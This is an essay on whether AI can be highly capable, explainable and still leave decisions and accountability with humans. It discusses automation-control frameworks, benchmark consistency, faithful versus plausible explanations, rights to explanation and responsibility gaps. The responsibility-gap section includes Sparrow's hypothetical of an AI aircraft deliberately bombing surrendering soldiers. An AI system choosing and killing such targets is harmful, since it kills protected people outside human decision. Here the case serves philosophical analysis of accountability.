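# Whether AI systems can be capable, explainable and leave decision responsibility with humans at once

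## The three-part aim, its origins and what capability means

Human-centred AI is an approach to designing artificial intelligence that grew out of human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Its advocates want AI systems to strengthen people's abilities rather than replace people. They ask for three things at once: the system should perform its task very well, people should be able to get an explanation of its outputs, and people should still make the decisions and answer for them.

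One system may not be able to meet all three aims. A very capable system may work in ways nobody can follow. An explanation may win people's trust even if nothing in it is true. A person who makes the final decision may replace the system's right answer with a wrong one.

A radiologist might read knee scans with an AI that is more accurate than she is. For each scan, the AI produces a finding, such as a torn ligament, and explains it with a highlighted patch of the image and a sentence about what the patch shows. She looks at both the finding and the explanation, keeps or changes the finding, and signs the report. If the patient then has the wrong operation, she is accountable. This arrangement appears to meet all three parts of the aim. Whether it actually does depends partly on whether the highlighted patch had anything to do with the finding, whether she has the time and skill to check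 it, and whether her changes make the reports better or worse.

### From one scale to two dimensions

For decades engineers described the division of work between people and machines with a single scale. The best-known version is a list of ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Shneiderman (2020) reproduces and criticizes it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. At level 7 the computer acts and informs the human afterwards. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human. The radiologist works at about level 4 or 5.

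The list has a built-in trade-off, because a designer can add automation only by reducing human control. In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues refined the scheme by splitting the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), but in Shneiderman's view full automation remained the implied goal. The car industry's six levels for self-driving vehicles have the same trade-off. Sheridan remarked that people had taken his levels more seriously than he expected.

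Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, replaced the line with a plane. Automation runs along one axis and human control along the other, and a system can be high on both. He works the idea through with devices that give pain relief to hospital patients:

| Automation | Human control | Everyday example | Pain-relief design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Mousetrap | A drip that delivers a fixed dose |
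| Low | High | Bicycle, piano | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose; a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes prevents overdosing |
| High | Low | Airbag, pacemaker | A machine picks doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors |
| High | High | Digital camera | The patient squeezes the trigger, sensors and machine learning set a safe dose, and a hospital control centre watches over hundreds of devices |

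The last row is the usual target, but other rows suit some tasks. An airbag has to fire before anyone could approve it, and someone learning the piano needs to play it themselves. Either extreme can be dangerous. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that an automatic flight-control system could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes trading algorithms that could upset a market before any trader has time to react, which makes the trader's authority meaningless. Excessive human control can also kill people, which is why aircraft have interlocks that stop a pilot from engaging reverse thrust in the air.

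In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a later summary of his work, Shneiderman (2022) claims that creative designers can imagine highly automated systems that keep people in control. The examples establish at least that the old trade-off between automation and human control is not inevitable, since a modern camera gives its owner more of both than an old one did.

They do less to show that the radiologist can have both. Someone taking a photograph knows what she wants and can see whether she got it. When the autofocus picks a bush instead of the person behind it, she notices and taps the person. The radiologist has to judge whether a finding is true, and the screen doesn't show her whether she is right. If the AI is better than she is at that judgement, overriding it may reduce accuracy, a problem the camera owner doesn't have. Shneiderman also lists difficulties that he leaves open.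 People lose skills they may need when the automation fails, and they struggle to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act. There is also no objective measure yet of how much control or automation a system has, so a company can simply claim that its product has high levels of both.

### Explanations and the last word

The other founding framework comes from Wei Xu, a human factors psychologist who in 2019 drew a triangle of technology, human factors and ethics. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) reasons that technology without ethics risks harming people, technology without attention to its users goes unadopted, and good intentions without technical progress produce little that is new or works at scale. Xu's framework gives explanation and human authority a firmer place than Shneiderman's diagram does. *Enabling human-centered AI* (Xu and Dainoff, 2021) names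 the design goals as usable and explainable AI, human-controlled AI and ethical AI, with humans inside the system as "the ultimate decision makers". *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff and colleagues, 2021) applies the same requirement both to older automation that follows fixed rules and to AI that learns and adapts. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (Xu, 2025) keeps that requirement even where the AI takes the initiative and works as something like a collaborator.

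Shneiderman dislikes that last idea and wants computers to remain tools. The two also differ over explanation. In his 2021 magazine essay *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman supports explanations because they let people understand a decision and seek redress if it was unfair or wrong. But he thinks it is better to prevent the need for explanations, with control panels that let users follow the process as it happens. Xu makes transparency and explainability one of nine standing principles. He concedes that these principles often conflict, as explainability can with performance, and recommends balancing them case by case. Xu, who helped build the three-part aim, therefore does not assume that its parts are compatible.

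Xu argues that humans should have the final say partly because AI on its own will not be able to handle many complex or unfamiliar situations in the foreseeable future. That forecast has held up poorly on tasks with clear boundaries and checkable answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that where AI overtook human experts on such tasks, it repeatedly went from well below their level to at or above it in one to two years. Shneiderman's essay gives a stronger reason, which is that people, not machines, are responsible for what happens when they use automation. This would still hold if the AI never made a mistake that a human could catch. Someone has to be accountable for the decisions, but that doesn't mean humans will make better ones.

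An older, blunter version of this point, attributed to a 1979 IBM training presentation, is roughly that a computer cannot be held accountable, so it must never make a management decision. Human-centred AI reflects the same concern about accountability but allows the machine a far larger role, since AI may do nearly all the work leading up to the decision. It also requires much more of the human. The IBM rule requires neither accuracy nor explanation, and a radiologist who signed every AI report unread would technically comply. The three-part aim requires effective control as well as formal authority, so she must be able to understand the decision in time and change it when she has good reason to.

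### What capability means

Capability has several components, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another:

- **Accuracy:** how often its outputs are right.
- **Reliability:** whether it is right every time, including on slightly different versions of the same task.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of task it can do.
- **Speed:** how quickly it produces an output.
- **Ability to act:** whether it can carry out steps itself, such as ordering a second scan or sending the report.

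Accuracy, speed, breadth and the ability to act put different kinds of pressure on the person in charge. The more accurate a system is, the less clear it is what she can add. A faster system leaves her less time to review its output, and a broader one works in areas where she is not an expert. A system that can act may do something irreversible before she reviews anything.

Capability also depends on whose performance is measured. Standalone capability is how well the AI does with no human involved. Joint performance is how well the human and the AI do together, measured on the final decision. Here that decision is the signed report, which is what affects the patient. Margondai and colleagues read the experimental record as showing that simply pairing a human with an AI often produces worse results than the stronger of the two would alone.

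Standalone comparisons can also mislead. Margondai and colleagues describe a test on 304 published diagnostic cases in which an AI system scored between 80% and 85.5% and a group of 21 physicians averaged 20%. The cases were unusually hard, and the physicians were generalists who could not use a search engine or consult a colleague. The AI's score is still impressive, but the test doesn't measure the gap between that AI and a doctor at work. The claim "more accurate than the radiologist" needs the same scrutiny.

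Reliability is the component least visible in ordinary scores. Most AI benchmarks, or standard test sets, report a single-try score, which is the chance that one answer to one question is right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) also measured consistency. They gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that keep the task but change names, order or layout. Every model answered every prompt six times.

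Kelly and colleagues used the six answers to estimate the chance that four answers to the same prompt would all be right. If *c* of the six are right, that chance is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), the number of ways to pick four right answers divided by the number of ways to pick any four. With five right out of six, it is 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the values for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

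| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and 29.4 points on consistency. Much of the wider gap on consistency is arithmetic, because small error rates compound when a test requires 16 right answers in a row. The models still did better than they would have if their errors fell at random. In that case, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score of 97.8% would give it only about 70% over 16 answers. It reached 92.4% because it gets nearly all prompts right every time and a few wrong almost every time.

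Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right. Someone supervising an AI may catch the second kind of error by running the same scan through the system twice. Rerunning it will not expose a mistake the system makes every time, so catching one requires other evidence or better judgement.

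Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to reduce them. Turning down the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon lowered its score by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and by 3.1 points on vision tasks. These numbers shouldn't be applied to radiology, because counting mugs is a different task from reading an image of a knee, and the benchmark includes only prompts that some model had already failed. The results also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual human raters, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores, even though every question that fewer than three of four raters solved had already been removed. Nobody measured how consistent the raters were.

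Human and model accuracy were negatively correlated across types of task (−0.64), so the two tended to struggle with different tasks. They could therefore gain from working together, if each relies on the other at the right times.

### Why not settle for less?

The argument for high capability starts from the harm that errors cause. A missed tear leaves a patient walking on a damaged knee, and a falsely reported one may lead to needless surgery. The argument assumes that a more capable system makes fewer such errors. Suppose a hospital reads 10,000 scans a year and can choose between a system that gets 92% right and one that gets 95% right. The better system would give 300 fewer patients a wrong report. The moral premise is that a hospital that knowingly accepts 300 extra wrong reports owes those patients a reason. Choosing the weaker system therefore needs a justification, and one might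 be that the hospital's doctors can follow how it works and correct it.

I suspect most of the problems lie in the premise about fewer errors. The 300 patients benefit only if the gain in standalone capability also reduces errors in the signed reports. Counting errors also treats them all alike, although a system that makes fewer mistakes overall might make worse ones, or concentrate them on one group of patients.

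For many uses, a system only has to be capable enough. Past some point extra accuracy adds little, and effort is better put into explanation and control. As Shneiderman notes, mistakes by systems that recommend films or restaurants are usually less serious. With knee scans the threshold is harder to find. One percentage point across a million scans is 10,000 reports, and Kelly and colleagues show how two systems that both look good enough on a single try can differ greatly when the work has to be right every time. The threshold also moves, because once a better system is on sale, a hospital that keeps the old one is choosing to accept errors that no system could avoid last year. Even so, extra capability that never affects the final decision does not help the patient, so there is no reason to sacrifice explanation or control for it.

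### Three questions of compatibility

Whether the aim is achievable breaks down into three questions, one for each pair of its parts.

The question about combining capability with explanation is whether the AI that reads scans best can also correctly explain what produced its finding, or whether the hospital has to accept a weaker model to get a correct explanation.

*Capability with a human final say.* If the radiologist can change any of the AI's findings, are the reports she signs as accurate as the AI's own, or do her changes make them less accurate?

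*Explanation with real human judgement.* Does the explanation help her tell the AI's right findings from its wrong ones, or just make her more comfortable signing?

Even if each pair of aims can be met, it may not be possible to meet all three together. Any two of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} share a number, but no number belongs to all three. Similarly, one hospital might use an excellent AI whose explanations are correct but take an hour to read, so no radiologist on a normal shift can use them. A second might give radiologists the final say without losing the AI's accuracy, because they change a finding only when they know something the AI doesn't, such as an old injury, and otherwise sign it without knowing how the AI reached it. A third might use a simple model that a radiologist can check in a minute but that misses more tears. Each pair of aims is met at one of these hospitals,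 but none of them meets all three.

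## What counts as an explanation and why people want one

The radiologist's screen shows a highlighted patch on the knee and a sentence about what the patch contains, and people would call either one an explanation. They might also call a printout of the model's code an explanation, or a leaflet on how the hospital tested the model. Krishnan (2020) complains in *Against Interpretability* that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. That makes it hard to tell whether any technique gives people what they asked for.

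### Explaining one output and explaining a whole model

A bank loan shows the differences more easily than a scan, because a simple lending rule fits on one line. Suppose a bank scores its applicants like this, with income and debt in thousands:

score = income − 0.5 × debt + 2 × years in current job

The bank lends to anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant who earns 35,000, owes 12,000 and has four years in her job scores 35 − 6 + 8 = 37, so the bank turns her down.

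This formula is an interpretable model, meaning its form is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output without a separate explanation. Size also matters, because no loan officer could follow the sum if the formula had 5,000 terms instead of three.

Now suppose the bank switches to a neural network, a model with millions of internal numbers that a computer adjusted until the outputs matched past loans. Staff can look up every number and still not know why the applicant failed. They need a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for an opaque model's output afterwards.

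One kind of explanation is a feature-importance chart, which has a bar for each input showing how far that input moved the score up or down. An average applicant who earns 40,000, owes 10,000 and has five years in the job scores 45. The rejected applicant scored eight points less, and on her chart, five of those points would come from income, two from time in the job and one from debt. Anyone can confirm these figures with the one-line formula, but if a network produced the score, a program has to estimate them by changing the inputs and recording what happens to the output.

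A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the result. For example, the applicant would have got the loan with 3,000 more in income. That helps if she expects a raise. But she would also have got it if she had owed 6,000 less or been in her job another 18 months, so somebody at the bank has to choose which of these to tell her. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, also points out that a counterfactual describes a single case with a different result and gives no general rule for other cases.

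The chart and the counterfactual each explain one output. To explain the whole model, the bank could train a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, to imitate the network, and check how often the two agree on new applications. The applicant wants to know why the bank turned her down, while a regulator may want to know whether it regularly turns down seasonal workers. A thousand charts about individual applicants might not reveal that pattern.

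The "explanations" these methods give describe how the model works, not how the world works, as Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The chart shows that a low income took five points off the applicant's score, but not whether people on low incomes repay less often. Rudin finds the word "explanation" misleading and wants high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explanations of opaque ones.

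### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation correctly states what produced the output. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose one hospital's scanner prints a small marker on urgent scans, and the AI relies on that marker because urgent scans more often show torn ligaments. The AI reports a torn knee ligament and gives the radiologist the explanation "the ligament fibres are interrupted". She finds this plausible, since she might have written it herself, but the AI based its finding on the marker. A faithful explanation would mention the marker. She would find it absurd, which would help her because she would stop trusting the finding.

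An explanation can also be partly faithful. Buijsman thinks that heatmaps, which colour the areas of an image that mattered most to the output, correctly describe some of a model's behaviour. They don't show why an area mattered. People see a highlighted shovel and conclude that the model recognized a shovel, when it may have responded to the colour or the shape. A highlighted patch over the ligament could mislead the radiologist in the same way. Simplified copies can be wrong about some cases altogether. If the bank's list of rules agrees with the network on 95 applicants out of 100, it gives the wrong account of the other five, and no applicant can tell whether she is one of them.

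The philosophers Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma see an endless regress here, because anyone who uses a tool to explain an opaque model then needs some reason to trust the tool. Buijsman replies that the regress can stop. In the loan example, a bank employee can check the counterfactual by typing in an income of 38,000 and seeing whether the network approves the loan. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues on more practical grounds that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' working understanding of a system, make clinician-AI teams more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. Experiments are needed to find out how often they do. The same doubt about faithfulness applies to a language model's stated reasoning, the text it writes before its answer.

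### Explanation and verification

Verifying that an output is right is different from explaining it. For example, a machine-checked proof can establish that a theorem is true without helping people understand why.

In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in a blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerned two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large grid with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. The proofs establish that this is impossible for the permanent over ordinary numbers.

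Aaronson notes that both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem mathematicians care about. After that, a mathematician can rely on the result without having followed the argument. But to learn why changing some signs makes the calculation so much harder, or which idea in the proof would help with other problems, she still needs to read the proof or a better exposition of it.

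When there is an easy and conclusive way to check a result, a faithful explanation of the model adds nothing to confidence in that result. For example, someone who has checked an AI's proof can trust the theorem without knowing how the AI found the proof.

The radiologist can't check the AI's answer this way. Surgery would settle whether the ligament is torn, but the point of the scan is to find out who needs surgery. Her hospital might test the AI on 1,000 knees that surgeons later examined and find that it got 95% of them right, but she still wouldn't know whether it was right about today's scan. A highlighted patch may help her even if it isn't faithful, because it shows her where to look and she can examine the ligament herself. The patch then makes the finding more legible, meaning easier for her to follow and check, without explaining what the model did.

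### Explanations for finding errors

The most practical argument for explanation concerns mistakes:

1. Even a very accurate system is sometimes wrong, and its accuracy rate doesn't show which outputs are wrong.
2. The person who makes the decision should catch as many of those errors as she reasonably can.
3. Knowing what produced an output helps her tell a right one from a wrong one.
4. She should therefore get an explanation of each output that matters.

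The philosopher Alex John London thinks hospitals should judge a system by how well it has performed in careful tests, rather than by whether it can be explained. Buijsman sets out London's examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, and patients suffered for it until trials showed that the theory was false. On London's view, a preference for simpler but less accurate models may amount to a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable systems against that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

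Buijsman objects that London compares AI with a treatment, lithium, when an AI that reads scans is used for diagnosis. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say that she prescribed it because this patient has these symptoms and trials found that the drug helped people like him. The objection is fair, but much of London's argument still holds. A hospital that has to choose between a well-tested system and one that merely offers good explanations should take the tested one. But testing can't replace the doctor's first reason, the one about this patient's symptoms, because a trial measures how a system does on average and a radiologist has to judge a particular knee.

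Krishnan questions whether finding errors requires explanations. She treats interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified belief or preventing discrimination, and warns that people who treat it as the goal overlook other means. For example, software can flag a scan unlike anything in the training data. Sometimes the outputs alone are enough. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, recalls that Tesla's driving software mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. Anyone can guess the cause from the moon's shape and colour.

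But the guess came after the cars had slowed, and subtler errors leave fewer clues. A flag on an unusual scan doesn't show whether the AI handled it sensibly. Krishnan's objection therefore weakens the third premise without refuting it. Explanations are one way to find errors, and they are worth using only if people who have them catch more errors than people who use the alternatives. Buijsman accepts that this is partly an empirical question.

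### Explanations for contesting a decision

People on the receiving end of a decision have their own use for an explanation:

1. Someone whom a decision harms should be able to challenge it if it is mistaken.
2. To challenge it, she has to know what it rested on.
3. The result and the system's accuracy rate don't tell her that.
4. She should therefore get an explanation.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes an Australian system that sent debt notices to people on welfare benefits. It estimated each person's fortnightly earnings by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a fruit picker earned 2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. The system would estimate her income at 1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and send her a notice for a debt she didn't owe. After campaigners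 publicized the method, people used this information to get their notices corrected, and they didn't need a detailed account of how the system had handled their own files.

Evidence that something went wrong may not be enough to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, took a personality test for each and got none of the jobs. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognized possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh asks what would have happened if Behm's father had not been a lawyer. Most people who learn that they were rejected because of a test score or a credit score don't know what the employer took that score to show, so they can't say what is wrong with using it.

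Krishnan replies that investigators can find discrimination by comparing results across groups. Under a rule of thumb used by US regulators, a group's hiring rate prompts suspicion if it is less than 80% of another group's. If an employer hires 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, the second group's rate is only 60% of the first's. Investigators can make this comparison without examining how any model works. But Vredenburgh explains that under US law the suspicious pattern obliges the employer to justify the hiring practice, so the statistics lead to a demand for explanation. The statistics also do little for one person with an unusual complaint. She may accept every fact in her file but dispute how the decision-maker weighed them, and Buijsman sees no good substitute for an explanation in that case.

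### The reasons people are owed

Vredenburgh's own argument goes further, because it would hold even if the decision were correct. She opens with Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. K. could not have followed rules that nobody would show him, and he could not defend himself either. Her name for what he lacks is "informed self-advocacy". It covers having a say in what the rules are, planning one's conduct around them and holding officials to account when they misapply them. The argument runs:

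1. Some institutions hold power over people who can't realistically avoid them. They are legitimate and fair only if those people can advocate for themselves in this way.
2. Opaque rules, whether in an algorithm or an office, take that ability away.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Explanations don't cost too much.
5. People therefore have a right to them.

Vredenburgh spends most of her argument on the premise about cost. An explanation has to be true and people have to understand it, and these requirements conflict. A simple account leaves things out, a full one is useful only to experts, and a personal one for everybody would be prohibitively expensive. She would instead require a general description of the rules, the reasons for them and free access to someone who can help. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices that read "failure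 to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ask which form they had forgotten to sign. If even a general description would be badly inaccurate, her answer depends on the stakes. She would rule out opaque systems that impose serious harms or withhold entitlements when people have no chance to learn how to comply. She allows vaguer explanations where a system distributes benefits such as jobs.

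*No right to an explanation*, a philosophical reply to this conclusion, argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Another objection is that human officials don't meet this standard either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque, and suspect that critics ask too much of machines because they overestimate people. For example, a loan officer may sincerely believe he rejected an applicant because of her debts when the real reason was her accent.

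Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the double standard argument in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the worry that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise seems doubtful. If a bank's loan officer and its network are equally opaque, the bank has a reason to want more transparency from both, and the network may be easier to improve. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that two kinds of situation call for a double standard. Scale could also justify one, because a prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants he sees, whereas one network may judge every applicant at every branch. The double standard objection hardly applies to Vredenburgh, who asks for the same explanations from human bureaucracies, such as Kafka's court.

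### Robbins's catch

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, thinks that demands for explainable AI defeat themselves, because an explanation is useless if nobody can judge it, and anyone who can judge it does not need it. The bank's network might, for example, refuse a loan and give as its explanation that the applicant is short and lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood. A loan officer can reject that explanation only because he already knows that height and race are unacceptable grounds and that debt and income are acceptable ones. But a bank that knows which grounds are acceptable can write them into an ordinary program and do without machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data for itself.

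Buijsman answers that people can often judge reasons they couldn't have written down. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a cat and whether someone's reasons for saying so are sensible, but programmers never managed to write rules that define what a cat looks like, which is why they turned to machine learning. The loan formula suggests another reply, which is that a bank may know that debt should count against an applicant without knowing whether each thousand owed should lower her score by half a point or a whole one. Machine learning can work that out from past loans.

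The catch still applies when a system relies on patterns that the person checking it doesn't know about. Robbins imagines a diagnostic system that bases its finding on a very specific eye colour. A doctor can't tell whether that is a discovery or a fluke, so the explanation gives her no grounds for accepting or overruling the diagnosis, although it may give researchers something to test. Such cases are likely to become more common as systems improve. If an AI detects torn ligaments from a texture that no radiologist has noticed, even a perfectly faithful explanation won't help a radiologist judge whether the finding is right.

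Robbins also argues that the duty to explain depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. He would exempt software that classifies moles as cancerous or harmless, since dermatologists can't fully put into words what they see and a positive result leads only to a biopsy. That overlooks the risk that the software classifies a cancerous mole as harmless and the patient goes home. He is more convincing on card fraud, where the bank's software blocks a payment, because the customer knows whether she made it and can correct a mistake.

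### How much explanation each argument requires

| Purpose | Who needs the explanation | What it has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | The person deciding, such as the radiologist | What produced this output, faithfully and in time to act on it |
| Contesting a decision | The person it affects | The data and the rule behind her case, and where to appeal |
| Giving people the reasons they are owed | Everyone subject to the rule | The general rule, what justifies it and how to meet it |

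Explanations used to find errors are the most technically demanding. The radiologist needs a faithful account of a single output, in terms she can judge, while she is still reviewing the scan. Robbins directs explanations to her rather than to the patient because she is the one who can accept or overrule the finding. She could learn what to watch for from a description of how the model generally behaves, but not whether this particular finding is wrong.

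People contesting a decision often need less detail about the model and more about the rest of the process. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists six types of explanation, only one of which gives the reasons for a decision. Others cover the data used and the people responsible, including whom to contact for a human review. Someone whose file contains the wrong income can win her appeal with those two types alone. A counterfactual helps her plan her next application, but it doesn't show whether the refusal was justified.

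The reasons people are owed don't have to include a model's inner workings, so an opaque system might meet this demand if a general description of its rules is accurate enough. An interpretable model might still fail to meet it. The rejected applicant can see from the one-line formula exactly how she fell three points short, but not why the bank should count time in a job at all, when she may have changed employers four years ago for better pay.

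## What it takes for a decision to remain a person's

When a radiologist signs a report, the hospital records her as the person who decided. Whether the decision was really hers depends on her formal authority, effective control and answerability, and she can have one of these without the others.

Formal authority is the official right to make or reverse a decision, and the hospital's rules give it to the radiologist. If the hospital allows her only 20 seconds per scan, she keeps that authority but loses most of her effective control, because she rarely has time to find a good reason to change anything. A technician might have effective control without formal authority. When he changes how confident the AI has to be before it reports a tear, he alters hundreds of findings, although no rule gives him a say over patients. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to people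 who have a right to ask, and to face the consequences if it was wrong. The head of the department may have to answer for a scan she never saw.

The handbook chapter *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* distinguishes causal, moral and role responsibility. For example, a technician's setting may have caused a wrong finding, and a head of department answers for it because of her role, but neither fact shows that either of them deserves blame.

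Effective control comes in degrees. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of an AI that tells a plant operator to replace a pump because its pressure fluctuates. She can reject the warning. With more effort, she can raise the amount of fluctuation that counts as a fault and check whether the new limit would have missed past failures. A radiologist has the least control of this kind when her screen offers only "accept" and "reject", and none when her changes don't take effect. This is why *Human-controllable AI* requires a diagnostic system to carry out a doctor's correction.

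### Knowledge and control

Philosophers since Aristotle have held that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows what she is doing and it is up to her whether she does it. Kiener (2025) calls these the epistemic condition and the control condition. Matthias combines them in *The responsibility gap*, holding that a person is responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.

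Nobody would blame a nurse who unknowingly injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial. If she had ignored a recall notice, people would blame her for not knowing. The epistemic condition therefore covers what a person should have found out, so a radiologist who relies on an AI has some duty to learn its weaknesses. A nurse who hands over morphine at gunpoint meets the epistemic condition but fails the control condition, because she has no reasonable alternative.

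Some philosophers think "being able to do otherwise" is too strict a requirement. Suppose the scan software would secretly restore the AI's finding if the radiologist changed it. She studies the scan, agrees with the AI and signs. She couldn't have changed the report, yet she reached her own judgement, and the hospital could fairly blame her if she reached it carelessly. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead require "guidance control", which means the person acts through a process that is her own and that responds to reasons for and against the action.

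That may be enough for blame, but if a hospital wants people to make the decisions, she needs the power to change the result as well as a judgement of her own. Without that power, the software will send the wrong finding to the surgeon even when she spots the error.

### The responsibility gap

With an ordinary machine, the manual settles who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the machine when it works as described and the maker answers when it doesn't. If someone burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In 2004 Matthias argued that machines that learn break this arrangement:

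1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict what it will do.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules it acts on.
3. Neither its maker nor its operator can then predict or control everything it does.
4. For some of the harm it causes, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

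He calls these cases the responsibility gap, and he thinks it will widen because giving up such machines is not a realistic option. One of his examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who misses an important meeting as a result. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimize the average wait, but it couldn't have predicted this particular wait. Learning by trial and error also makes some mistakes unavoidable.

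The premise about prediction is very demanding. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but he is responsible for the bite because he knew the risk. Matthias allows that the lift company might be at fault for selling lifts without a proper warning, but treats that as a separate point. It may be the main point, because most harm from AI is of a kind somebody could have foreseen.

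He also considers having a human expert check each output and take responsibility for it. His example is software that detects lung cancer in microscope images. He objects that it is meant for rural areas with no pathologist, and that nobody would need the machine if it always came with an expert. This objection doesn't apply to the radiologist's hospital, which has an expert and wants the AI because the two together might make fewer mistakes.

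In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because the dead soldiers' relatives have a right to know who killed them and why. He then rules out the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and in any case they couldn't predict the choices of a system that learns from experience. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer sent the aircraft but did not choose the target. The machine can't be punished, since punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

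He compares the officer to one who fires long-range artillery and accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. But an officer who launches a weapon knowing she can't foresee its targets has still made a decision about that risk, and she can answer for it, though not for the decision to kill the particular soldiers the weapon targets.

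Sparrow expects that requiring a human to approve each attack will help only for a while, because combat will become too fast and enemies will jam the communication links. A human who makes the final decision may also depend on the machine for information. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but if an icon is wrong, it is unclear how responsible the pilot is for the resulting death.

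### Replies to the gap

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts responses to the responsibility gap by whether people believe it exists and whether it worries them. Daniel Tigard denies that it exists in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice with several sides: attributing an action to someone, asking for reasons and imposing consequences. On this view, the lift company could compensate the executive and explain why it built a lift that learns, even if nobody deserves moral blame for his wait.

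Kiener thinks the difficulty is that too many people are responsible. The radiologist who signs a wrong finding, the developers who trained the AI and the managers who bought it may all have contributed to the error, and each can blame the others. It is hard for an inquiry to divide responsibility among them, but it doesn't have to conclude that nobody is responsible.

Peter Königs thinks people have overstated the problem of responsibility gaps. He challenges those who believe in such gaps to show when they occur and why they would be so bad. People already live with harm that is nobody's fault, such as a death from lightning. One reply is that companies choose to deploy AI, and they will take less care if they never have to answer for the results. But the law can make a company pay for damage without proof that anyone was to blame, which would preserve much of the incentive to be careful.

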